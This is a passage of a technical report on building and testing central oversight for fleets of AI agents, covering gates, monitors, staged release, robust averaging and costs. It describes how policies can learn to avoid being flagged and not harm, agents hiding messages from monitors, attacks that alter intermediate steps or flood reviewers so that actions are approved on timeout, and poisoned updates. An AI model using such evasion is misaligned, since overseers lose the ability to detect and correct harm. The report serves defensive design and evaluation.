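Large penalties also do harm when the monitor raises many false alarms. Nearly all of the first monitor's alarms in the invented fleet are false, so penalising every refusal would mostly teach agents to avoid useful work. The operator can penalise only refusals confirmed by a person or an exact rule, and leave the other refusals out of training.

### Policies that depend on the gate

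A policy can become more dangerous without any harm appearing in its record. If the gate always replaces harmful proposals with sensible actions, so that the policy is never penalized for them, training does not discourage the policy from making them. The policy also learns only from situations it reaches with the gate in place, so without the gate it may fail in unfamiliar situations, as a policy trained by imitation can after its first mistake.

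Suppose the invented fleet's gate catches 90% of harmful actions, and over several updates the number of harmful actions the agents propose rises from 20 a day to 200. The gate now misses 20 a day, as many as the original policy would have caused with no gate. If the gate fails open for an hour, about eight harmful actions go through instead of 0.8.

Penalties reduce this dependence but may not remove it. Saunders and colleagues counted how often their trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe, although it had received a penalty for each one. They varied whether the agent kept learning, and whether it drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities or always took the most likely one:

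| | Random choice | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 attempts per game | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

In its normal state, the agent would have caused a catastrophe about once in 80 games without the Blocker. Always taking the most likely action did not help while learning continued, so random choice was not the main cause. A more likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what the agent learned earlier. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and 0.3. Agents that received penalties but were never blocked also never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games.

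These results come from one simple game and an old learning method, so the numbers will not carry over to a fleet of coding agents. But the count is easy to repeat, because every proposal already passes through the gate. An operator can track confirmed harmful proposals per 10,000 actions for each policy version. If that rate rises while actual harm stays flat, the fleet is relying more on the gate to prevent harm. The count leaves out any harmful proposals the monitor misses. A good result also applies only to the version tested, so a fleet that gets a new checkpoint every few hours would need a new result each time.

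The more direct test is to run the policy without the gate on copies of servers with made-up customers, where it can do no real harm. The operator examines the disks afterwards. Some runs should begin in situations that the gate normally prevents, such as halfway through a bad deletion. Comparing the results with runs of the same tasks with the gate in place shows how much of the policy's good behaviour persists without the gate.

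The other barriers must stay in place during such a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training and testing new models in sandboxes with restricted privileges, inside virtual machines, on a cluster with no internet connection. It also warns against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, so a monitor that can end the run should stay active after the gate is removed.

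### Keeping some monitors out of training

Training a policy directly against a monitor's verdict can make the monitor less informative, because the policy may learn to avoid being flagged instead of avoiding harm. Penalising the policy for actions that a monitor refused is one form of this training. An operator can accept the risk for some checks if it keeps others out of training entirely.

In Road Runner, the researchers already had such a check. The Blocker did not flag the agent's trips to the corner, but the game counted lost lives. For the invented fleet, the gate's rule about backups could supply penalties, with a language-model judge and a weekly human review of random records reserved as checks and not used for penalties. Like any second check, these should make different mistakes from the gate.

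OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, applies a similar division to a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines call for hiding this reasoning from automated graders, the programs that score a model's work for training. They still call for adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Graders can then penalise what a model does, while its reasoning remains useful to the monitors that read it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

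A policy document alone is not enough to maintain this division. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, confirms that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. It mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. That gives some reassurance about accidental exposure, but it does not show what would happen if a company trained on the reasoning deliberately and for longer. An operator can make accidents less likely by denying the training system permission to read the monitors' verdicts or the fields reserved for them.

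The operator also needs to check whether the monitors still work after each round of training. OpenAI reports measuring *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. It has also released test sets and code so that other developers can track monitorability across models and test new training methods. A fleet operator could use a simpler check, such as giving each new version of the agent the same practice tasks, having people label the results, and comparing the monitor's detection rate with its rate on the previous version.

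When a reserved monitor finds a problem, adding its verdicts to the reward would stop it from being an independent check. Retraining until the monitor flags nothing has much the same effect, even if its verdicts are never part of the reward. The operator can instead block the release and look for the cause. For example, if agents have been overwriting files to free space, the reward probably counts free space but not lost files. The service could count lost files directly by comparing each disk with its earlier copy.

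## How a central service fails

A central service gives every agent in a fleet the same connection, helpers, updates and data. A fault in any of these can affect agents that otherwise have nothing in common. These are the main failures:

| Failure | Likely first sign | Countermeasure | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Many agents go silent in the same minute | A fallback that each agent can carry out alone | Extra hardware and testing for every agent |
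| Overload | Waiting times for help rise | Fewer requests, or withdrawing agents early | More unaided mistakes, or lost work |
| Faulty update | Failures cluster in one version | Staged release | Urgent fixes arrive later |
| Shared error | The same failure in unrelated places | Different policies in parts of the fleet | More training, less pooling |
| Corrupted data | A few agents' updates differ sharply from the rest | Robust averaging | Honest but unusual agents count for less |
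| Blind spot | Often nothing until somebody complains | Outside records and a different kind of monitor | A second system to run |
| Concentration | An unusually large export or command | Separate keys and stores | Slower responses, weaker view across agents |

### When the service goes down

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

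*Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the police hotline began at about 8:57 p.m. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the app still listed passengers' trips as normal, and passengers could not reach customer service for long periods. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped taxis, although police reported no injuries.

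An app can give this false impression if it keeps displaying the last status it received. A safer design treats silence as a fault. Each agent sends a short message, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals, and the service raises an alarm if many agents miss several in a row. At one heartbeat every ten seconds, 1,000 agents would send only 100 messages a second.

Police said the preliminary cause was a system malfunction. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or explained what it had fixed.

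Stopping in place may be reasonable for one car in trouble on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block a ring road. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspect that the stopping rule did not allow for a failure on this scale. 凤凰网 reports that a draft Chinese national standard would require cars to control themselves sensibly when the connection or remote help fails. The operator would then have to put enough computing power in every car to do this, and test the cars with the connection cut.

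Baidu went without normal service in Wuhan for at least four months after the outage. In August, cars began to return to some outlying districts. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, regulators also stopped issuing new licences after the outage, which prevented other companies from adding robotaxis or expanding to new cities.

For a fleet of software agents, the more dangerous outage may be one in which the gates fail open, because the agents keep working and customers see nothing wrong. An operator can detect this by comparing the number of actions with the number of checks. If the invented fleet works around the clock and its check is available 99.9% of the time, the check is down for almost nine hours a year. The agents propose about 73,000 actions in that time, about seven of them harmful.

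A second copy of the service would roughly double its running cost. If the two copies failed independently, the expected downtime would fall to about 32 seconds a year. But copies that run the same software can crash on the same input, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

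City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

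Waymo had about 70 remote assistants across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to tell the city how that number compared with the number of cars in service. A lasting queue of requests forms when the number of cars per assistant exceeds the fan-out plus one. The fan-out here is the driving time between requests divided by the time each request takes, and the extra one is the car being helped.

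Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants, or 11.4 cars per assistant, and each request takes one minute. If each car needs help after every 30 minutes of driving, an assistant can handle 31 cars, and only about 26 of the 70 assistants are busy at any moment. If a power cut makes each car need help after every four minutes of driving, an assistant can handle only five cars. Each car then drives for four minutes, waits 6.4 minutes and gets one minute of help. At any moment, about 450 of the 800 cars are stopped, waiting for help.

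The real situation may have been worse, because the calculation treats the cars as independent. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering one car's request won't get it moving if the car in front is also stuck, so assistants may need to clear cars in a particular order.

The waiting time for an assistant is a better early warning than complaints from people on the street. Waymo told the city that its cars had handled the early stages without many problems, but the head of the city's emergency department said trouble had started almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A fleet therefore needs a separate emergency line whose staff do not also answer routine requests.

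Hiring enough assistants for the worst day is expensive. In the example, avoiding a lasting queue would take at least 160 people, about 134 of whom would be idle on a normal day. Waymo instead began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces requests for help but weakens a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. A car that wrongly decides to cross could cause a crash, which is worse than a delay.

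Waymo eventually paused the service, told cars to pull over and sent them back to depots in waves. It had not done so earlier because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic. An operator can avoid making this decision during a crisis by setting a limit beforehand, such as accepting no new trips once the average wait for help exceeds a minute, but it will lose fares on days when the problem would soon have passed. San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation.

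Overload can also let actions through without human review, because some approval systems allow an action if nobody answers in time. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how an attacker could flood the reviewers with requests, or submit a dangerous one on a Friday evening with a two-hour time limit. The paper's list of threats was generated by a language model and reviewed by experts, so it is better evidence of what could happen than of what has happened. A simple remedy is to refuse the action when time runs out, although harmless work submitted on a Friday evening then also has to wait until Monday.

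### One update for every machine

The security company CrowdStrike runs a system close to local gates with central rules. A program called a sensor runs on each customer's computer and monitors it for attacks, and CrowdStrike sends the sensor new detection rules from the cloud. According to The Hacker News (2024), a faulty set of rules crashed millions of Windows devices on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through:

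1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields. The sensor supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first real rules accepted any value in field 21, so the sensor never had to read it and nothing went wrong.
3. One of the new rules in July required a particular value in that field. The program that checked rules before release expected 21 values to be available, so it approved the rule.
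4. The sensor tried to read the missing value and went past the end of the list. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the replacement. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

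The company released new versions of the sensor gradually, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind (CrowdStrike, 2024). The faulty rules bypassed these precautions because they were configuration data, not a new version of the sensor. In a fleet of agents, a change to a monitor's threshold or a note in shared memory could bypass the release process in the same way, so anything that can change the behaviour of every agent needs the same precautions as a new software version.

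CrowdStrike has since adopted *staged release* for its rules as well. A new rule goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to larger and larger groups, called rings. After each step, the company collects data on crashes, false alarms and speed during a waiting period called *bake-in time*. If it finds a problem, it restores the previous version.

The invented fleet could give a new policy to ten agents for a day, then to 100 for a day, and then to all 1,000. A fault that crashes every agent would appear in the first group, before the other 990 received the policy. Rarer faults are harder to find. If a fault has a 1% chance of affecting each agent each day, the operator has about a 10% chance of seeing it in the first group and a 63% chance in the second. About a third of such faults would reach the whole fleet undetected.

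Waiting longer does not help if the canary group never meets the condition that triggers the fault. CrowdStrike's rules worked for months because none used field 21. The group should include unusual agents, such as those on servers with old software or no backups, as well as those whose customers complain least.

Staged release also delays good updates. A fleet that produces a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, would have about ten versions waiting if each one took two days to pass. The operator would have to release fewer versions or test each for less time. A rule that stops an attack in progress may be too urgent to delay, but an emergency route that skips the stages can spread a fault. One compromise is to use that route only to restore an old version.

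An agent must be able to restore an old version without the service, since it may be unable to contact the service after a crash. Each agent can keep its last working version and return to it after, say, two failed starts. This needs some extra storage, and somebody has to check that the old version still works with the current data.

### The same mistake everywhere

A policy can pass every stage of a release and still make a mistake in rare situations. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing at a task. If the agents fail independently, 10 will fail on average, and the number will almost always be below 25. If they are identical and receive identical input, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none does.

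The average is 10 in both cases, but an operator with enough staff to deal with 25 failures would almost never run short in the first case. In the second, it would face 975 more failures than it could handle about once in every 100 tasks. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√[*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)],

where *N* is the number of agents and *p* is each one's chance of failing. This gives about 3 failures when ρ = 0, 32 when ρ = 0.1 and 99 when ρ = 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes bad days much worse. Real fleets usually fall between the extremes, because agents with the same policy still observe different things. A citywide power cut makes their observations more alike.

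A good record is also less reassuring when agents are identical. If 1,000 agents each complete 50 tasks without a failure, but all receive the same input for each task, the operator has effectively run 50 tests, not 50,000. A fleet with a 1% chance of failing completely on each task would pass all 50 about 60% of the time.

Driverless cars have had faults of this kind. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes a further recall over flooded roads and a stoppage of about a dozen cars in holiday traffic. A shared policy does make repairs easier, since one corrected version can fix every car much faster than thousands of human drivers could be taught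 the same lesson.

The operator could limit the damage by giving each half of the fleet a separately trained policy. If the two policies failed independently, the chance of losing all 1,000 agents on one input would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half would rise to about 2%. This is worthwhile if the operator can cope with 500 failures but not with 1,000. It requires a second training run, and the policies will share many mistakes if they are trained on the same records. Training them on different records makes their mistakes less alike but loses some of the benefit of pooling.

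### Faulty and hostile data

One faulty agent can damage the policy of every other agent if the service averages their updates. Suppose nine agents each send an update of 1 and the tenth sends 1,000. The average is 100.9, but the median is 1. A *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 1. The median and trimmed mean are simple forms of *robust averaging*, which limits how far a minority can move the result.

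Real updates contain many numbers, and an attacker can keep each one within the normal range while pushing the policy in a harmful direction overall. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, therefore compare whole updates:

1. Each agent tries out the current policy and sends the server a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how to change the policy's weights to earn more reward.
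2. The server finds the gradients that are close to more than half of all those it received.
3. From these, it picks the one nearest to their average as a reference.
4. It discards every gradient that is too far from the reference and averages the rest.

The method works only if fewer than half of the agents are faulty and honest gradients are fairly similar. If every honest gradient is within σ of the true one, any two honest gradients are within 2σ of each other. Fan and colleagues show that a faulty gradient that passes the filter is then at most 3σ from the true one.

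In tests of the filter, ten agents trained to control a simulated running robot. Three were faulty and, depending on the test, sent random numbers, ignored the policy and acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. Under two standard methods without the filter, the ten agents did worse than one agent learning alone. When the faulty agents acted at random, the group didn't learn the task at all under either method. With the filter, the group did about as well as ten non-faulty agents.

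Their theorem suggests that faulty agents matter more in large fleets. The number of trajectories each agent needs grows in proportion to

1/*K*^(2/3) + α^(4/3),

where *K* is the number of agents, α is the faulty share and the target accuracy is fixed. For 1,000 honest agents this comes to 0.01, and with 1% of them faulty it rises only to 0.012. With 30% faulty it is 0.21, about the same as for ten honest agents. The formula leaves out constants that could change these comparisons, but adding more agents does nothing to shrink the second term.

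A filter that removes broken agents may not stop a clever attacker. Fan and colleagues designed an attack in which the faulty agents knew how the filter worked and coordinated to send gradients that would barely pass it, but this did only slight damage. However, *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the filter is vulnerable to a newer attack.

The method also requires a server that everyone can trust. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) describes an alternative in which the agents agree on the result among themselves. No single machine can then spoil the result, but the agents have to exchange more messages.

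Robust averaging can also discard the most useful data. Fan and colleagues assume that all agents face the same kind of environment. In a real fleet, agent 802 may send an unusual update because its server has no backup, and a filter that treats this as a fault would stop the shared policy from learning about missing backups. The operator should keep a list of filtered agents and have someone check any that appear repeatedly.

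A service cannot average the notes in a shared text memory. It can hold each note back until another agent confirms it independently, which would stop many false claims. However, only one agent may encounter a rare danger, so its warning might never be confirmed. The service could publish warnings immediately and require confirmation only for notes that say something is safe, since a false warning usually does less damage than a false assurance.

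### What the monitor doesn't see

A monitor can work as designed and still miss harm that never enters its records, for example because an agent used a password the service had no record of. In other cases the records exist but are hard to interpret. Reid and colleagues list agents that hide messages in ordinary text or communicate with each other in ways people can no longer follow. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that change an agent's intermediate steps but leave its final answer harmless, so a monitor that reads only final answers would miss them.

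Conditions can also change after an operator has tested its monitor. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. A monitor can have the same problem. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful actions in familiar situations and 30% in unfamiliar ones. If the share of harmful actions that happen in unfamiliar situations rises from 5% to 30%, the overall detection rate falls from 87% to 72%. The number of real alarms also falls, which could be mistaken for an improvement. People can detect the change by reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions, but harmful actions are so rare that the sample would need to be large or focused on unfamiliar situations.

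Using the same model for the agents and the monitor creates another blind spot. In the invented fleet, a monitor with a 90% detection rate misses two of the 20 harmful actions a day. If ten of the 20 come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, it misses all ten and one of the others, for a total of 11. A monitor built on a different model may catch more harm even if it is less capable. But the operator then has to pay for and maintain a second model, and even models from different companies may share mistakes if they learned from similar data.

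### Everyone's data and one off switch

An intruder who breaks into the central store may get every customer's data, rather than the data of the one customer whose agent was broken into. If 1,000 customers each had a separate store with a 1% chance of a break-in per year, an average of ten customers would lose data each year. One central store with the same 1% chance would have the same average, but any break-in would affect all 1,000 customers at once. A central store is easier to protect well, but it is also more attractive to attackers.

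Concentrated data can put a fleet at risk even without a break-in, because people may suspect that the fleet is a surveillance system. During protests in Los Angeles, activists claimed that Waymo had shared data from its cars' cameras with the police, Fortune (2026) reports. Protesters burned some of the cars, and Waymo suspended service downtown.

An operator can limit what could be stolen or misused by deleting details it does not need and encrypting each customer's records with a different key, although this makes patterns across customers harder to find. An export much larger than usual should raise an alarm, whoever requested it.

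Control over the fleet is just as concentrated. Somebody who stole the password for a fleet-wide stop could deliberately cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, and somebody who could send out policy updates could do worse. Requiring two people to approve such commands makes both attacks harder, but it could delay the response to an emergency by minutes. The operator could let one person pause a single district or policy version and require a second person for anything larger. Stopping agents and updating them should also require different passwords.

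The people a fleet is harming may not have the power to stop it. During the San Francisco power cut, city staff had to move some stalled cars themselves, but they could not order Waymo to suspend its service, and the mayor had to contact the company's executives. A California law now provides for emergency services to tell driverless cars to avoid an area. The official who led the hearing contrasted the law's 30-second requirement with the roughly 50 minutes city staff had spent on hold. Giving outsiders even this limited control adds another source of mistakes and another way for attackers to get in, so the service has to verify who sent each order and limit the area it can cover.

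## Testing and costing the service before relying on it

An operator can find many of these failures before the service controls a single agent. A sensible order of trials starts with old records, which are cheap to test on and can't harm anyone, and adds live agents gradually:

| Trial | What it tests | Result that should halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay old records | Whether the monitor flags harm that has already happened | It misses a known harmful action, or flags more harmless ones than people could review |
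| Run silently beside live agents | False alarms, delay and gaps in the records | One cause keeps producing false alarms, checks take too long, or actions have no record |
| Insert harmful actions in a safe copy | Whether the gate stops them | More of them take effect than the limit allows, or one takes effect after a refusal |
| Gate a small part of the fleet | Whether agents can still do their work | Gated agents finish noticeably less than the others, or harm gets through |
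| Widen | Whether the service can handle the load | Waiting times or alarms per agent rise as agents join |

The operator should set the limits before anyone sees the results, because the team that built the monitor usually wants it to pass. Wei Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes doing this on a live system of language-model agents. The monitor looked for errors that the system had turned into plausible but false content, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. Before reading the trial data, Wu set three conditions for switching the monitor on: no uncorrected source of repeated false alarms, at least one real catch or a clean run, and almost no cost on days without alarms. The record of what went wrong is more useful than the detection figures, which may not apply elsewhere because they come from one person's test of their own monitor on one system.

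### From old records to live agents

In a replay, the monitor reads stored trajectories one step at a time, without access to anything recorded later. Wu's monitor flagged all six known cases and none of four harmless outputs, but it missed all four cases of types that its rules did not cover. Of the system's 24 past incidents, 16 had left no trace in the content the monitor read. A replay should therefore include every past incident, even those the monitor was not designed to catch.

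Replay is also a cheap way to choose a threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that flags coding agents when they get stuck in loops. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The strict threshold would suit a gate that acts automatically, while the looser one would suit a monitor that alerts a person.

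Some monitors should go no further than this. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of harmless ones. At that rate, if the invented fleet had 20,000 harmless runs a day, the monitors would raise nearly 5,900 false alarms.

The records may be wrong. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that running a second, independent checking program on the same records as the monitor exposed a fault in how the researchers had placed events in them. Replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, because the old records contain no refusals.

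During a silent run, the monitor logs what it would have refused while the agents carry on. The invented fleet takes about 200,000 harmless actions a day, so even one day gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, though the run should also include unusual periods such as the end of a quarter. A silent run is also a good time to measure misses, because customers complain about harm whether or not the monitor flagged it. If it had flagged 45 of the 50 harmful actions they reported, its detection rate would be around 90% for the kinds of harm customers notice. Once the gate is on, customers can report only the harm it missed. People should still read the alarms during a silent run, since they may be able to repair some of the damage.

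In Wu's first live run, the monitor raised false alarms about a star rating that around ten sources legitimately repeated. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. But while preparing to switch it on, Wu found that the monitor's own tests had been adding made-up failures to the live records for about two months. The program that started the monitor also never loaded the setting that would turn it on, so it would have stayed silent indefinitely. After Wu fixed this, the monitor's verdicts still did not affect the system's quality scores for a day, although the reports stated that they did.

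A test that inserts a harmful action should cover every step from the agent's proposal to the disk. In a replica of the environment, the operator has an agent propose deleting the only copy of a made-up customer's records, then checks the disk to see whether the records are still there. Some cases should run with the monitor disconnected, to check that deletions are then blocked. In a system that had once run 67 checks for months without any of them doing anything, Wu turned off each detection rule in turn to confirm that the case it guarded against then got through.

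Gating a small part of the fleet mainly tests whether agents can still work. Ten agents from the invented fleet take 2,000 actions a day, with one harmful action every five days on average. There is a 9% chance that they take no harmful actions in 12 days, so a trial without any is weak evidence that the gate prevents harm. Wu's monitor raised no alarms in the 12 days recorded after it went live, so Wu reported the share of alarms that were real as undefined, rather than the more flattering "no false alarms". If the trial goes badly, the operator should be able to return to silent running by changing one setting.

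Operators can then roll out the gate in the same stages as a new policy. They should repeat the replay and the inserted cases for each new version of the policy or the monitor.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the operator inserts 300 harmful actions and the service stops them all. If its true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰.

If a monitor misses none of 300 test cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have only a 4.9% chance of catching all 300. In general, *n* cases without a miss put the upper limit at about 3/*n*, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Many monitors would do much worse. One with a 90% detection rate would miss about 30 of the 300.

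The test cases are often not independent. If the 300 cases are variations on ten scripts, and the monitor catches either every version of a script or none, the operator has in effect run only ten tests. Passing all ten shows only that the miss rate is below 26%. Dividing the 300 cases equally among five kinds of harm leaves 60 for each, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate for each kind at about 5%.

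The result also applies only to harms like those inserted. If these make up 80% of actual harm, and the monitor misses everything else, its overall miss rate could be about 21% despite a perfect test. An attacker who looks for gaps can raise that rate further. Past incidents, including those at other companies, are a better source of test cases than the monitor's own rules, which reflect the harms its designers already had in mind.

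### A yearly budget

The prices in this example are invented. Training each agent separately costs $2,000 a year per agent, while pooled training costs $200,000 plus $200 per agent. Oversight has a fixed cost of $500,000. Each agent also needs $146 for checks, which is 200 actions a day for 365 days at $0.002 each, and $200 for reviewers. For 1,000 agents:

| | Separate training, no oversight | Pooled training with oversight |
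|---|---|---|
| Training | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Fixed cost of oversight | – | $500,000 |
| Checks | – | $146,000 |
| Reviewers | – | $200,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,246,000 |

The central service saves $754,000. For *n* agents, the saving is

$1,454 × *n* − $700,000,

so the service breaks even at about 482 agents. With 100 agents it would lose about $555,000.

The annual budget of $200,000 for reviewers is realistic only if a second check removes most false alarms. At $50 an hour, it pays for about 11 hours of review a day, enough for the 116 daily alarms left after that check. Reviewing all 2,018 of the first monitor's daily alarms would cost about $3.1 million a year.

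The training saving could also shrink or disappear. If the agents differ so much that they need several shared policies, each extra policy costs another $200,000. With four policies the service still saves $154,000, but with five it loses $46,000. If the differences remove the training saving entirely, oversight adds $846,000, or $846 per agent, which only the harm it avoids can justify. The saving also disappears if the operator could have trained one agent and copied it instead of spending $2,000 to train each one.

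Whether or not pooling saves money, oversight is worth buying only if its own benefits exceed its cost. The $754,000 is not evidence that they do, because an operator could pool the training, skip the oversight and save $1.6 million.

### When the harm avoided is worth the cost

A simple test is whether

*A* × *p* × *q* × *H* > *C*,

where *A* is the number of actions a year, *p* the share that are harmful, *q* the share of harmful actions the whole service stops, *H* the average cost of one and *C* the yearly cost of oversight, including harmless work it holds up.

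The hypothetical fleet takes 73 million actions a year, 7,300 of them harmful. After both checks, 81% of the harmful actions reach a reviewer. If reviewers refuse all of those, the service stops about 5,900 harmful actions a year. Delaying 100 harmless actions a day at $1 each raises the annual cost of oversight to $882,500, so the service is worthwhile if the average harmful action would cost more than $149. If reviewers wrongly approve half of the harmful actions that reach them, that break-even figure doubles to $298.

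The average cost of a harmful action can obscure where the service's benefit comes from. If one harmful action a year costs $1 million and the other 7,299 cost $20 each, the average is $157, which just passes the test. But most of the benefit comes from an 81% chance of stopping the $1 million action. A narrower gate for that kind of action might give nearly the same protection for much less money.

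### What checks and logs cost in 2026

Actual prices for checks vary much more than the example suggests. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a central gate, sold by Amazon's cloud business, that compares each tool call with written rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists this at $0.000025 per request, and also lists a language-model evaluator for judging agents' work. Google sells a screening service for attacks and data leaks, priced on Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page. An operator could also write its own check and run it on one of the models in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is what each would cost the invented fleet, if each model check reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 and the screening service reads 2,000:

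| Check on every action | Cost per check | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AWS rule check | $0.000025 | $1,825 |
| Google screening service | $0.0002 | $14,600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, introductory price | $0.0019 | $137,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | $0.0038 | $274,000 |
| AWS model evaluator | $0.006 | $438,000 |

The invented $0.002 is therefore about right for a short model check in late 2026, but many checks are longer. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, plus 2,300 to 3,400 to set up each run. For runs of ten actions, this would cost $0.004 to $0.005 per action at the introductory Gemini price. Language-model judges in *StateMirror* (2026) used up to 19,200 tokens per action. At that length, checks alone would cost the fleet more than $1 million a year, which exceeds the $754,000 saving.

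Cost rises fastest when a monitor rereads an agent's whole history before each action. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that the number of tokens read then grows with the square of the run's length. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, reading 200 actions once takes 200,000 tokens, but rereading the whole history at each action takes 20.1 million. At the introductory price for input, rereading costs about $5,500 per agent per year, compared with $55 for reading once. The operator could shorten runs, or reread the history only before risky actions.

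Checks also take time. The judges tested in *StateMirror* took a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action, which would delay an agent by 48 to 59 minutes a day. A program that looked directly at the agent's workspace took 1.5 milliseconds, but it detects only tool calls that don't match the workspace's contents. In *MCAIR* (2026), judges took one to three seconds, while a probe on the model's internal activations took under a fifth of a millisecond. Connecting a monitor adds little time by itself. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a whole call with one monitor attached took 1.3 milliseconds, not counting any real checking.

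Operators can't predict the delay from the type of guard alone. *MENTOR* (2026) compares several guards that check tool calls against policies. An agent using Llama 3.1 took 0.59 seconds per call without a guard, 0.57 with AgentSpec, 3.0 with DynaGuard and 30.7 with Progent. The silent run is a good time to measure the delay on the operator's own fleet.

Logging is cheap unless it includes images. According to CloudZero, AWS charged $0.50 per gigabyte to take in standard logs in 2026. The invented fleet's short records would cost about $37 a year, and adding a screenshot of every action would raise that to about $36,500, before any volume discount or long-term storage. The fleet's people and fixed cost, at $700,000 a year, add far more to the total than logs or checks.

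### What to measure after launch

These measures show whether the service still works once it controls the fleet:

- *Missed harms* are harmful actions that took effect, counted by the date of the action and not the date somebody noticed. Recent months will always look better than they were, because some harm takes months to come to light.
- *False alarms* need a separate count for each type of action and policy version.
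- *Delay* is how long actions wait, including the slowest ones. *StateMirror*'s workspace check had a median of 1.5 milliseconds, but one in 20 took more than 300.
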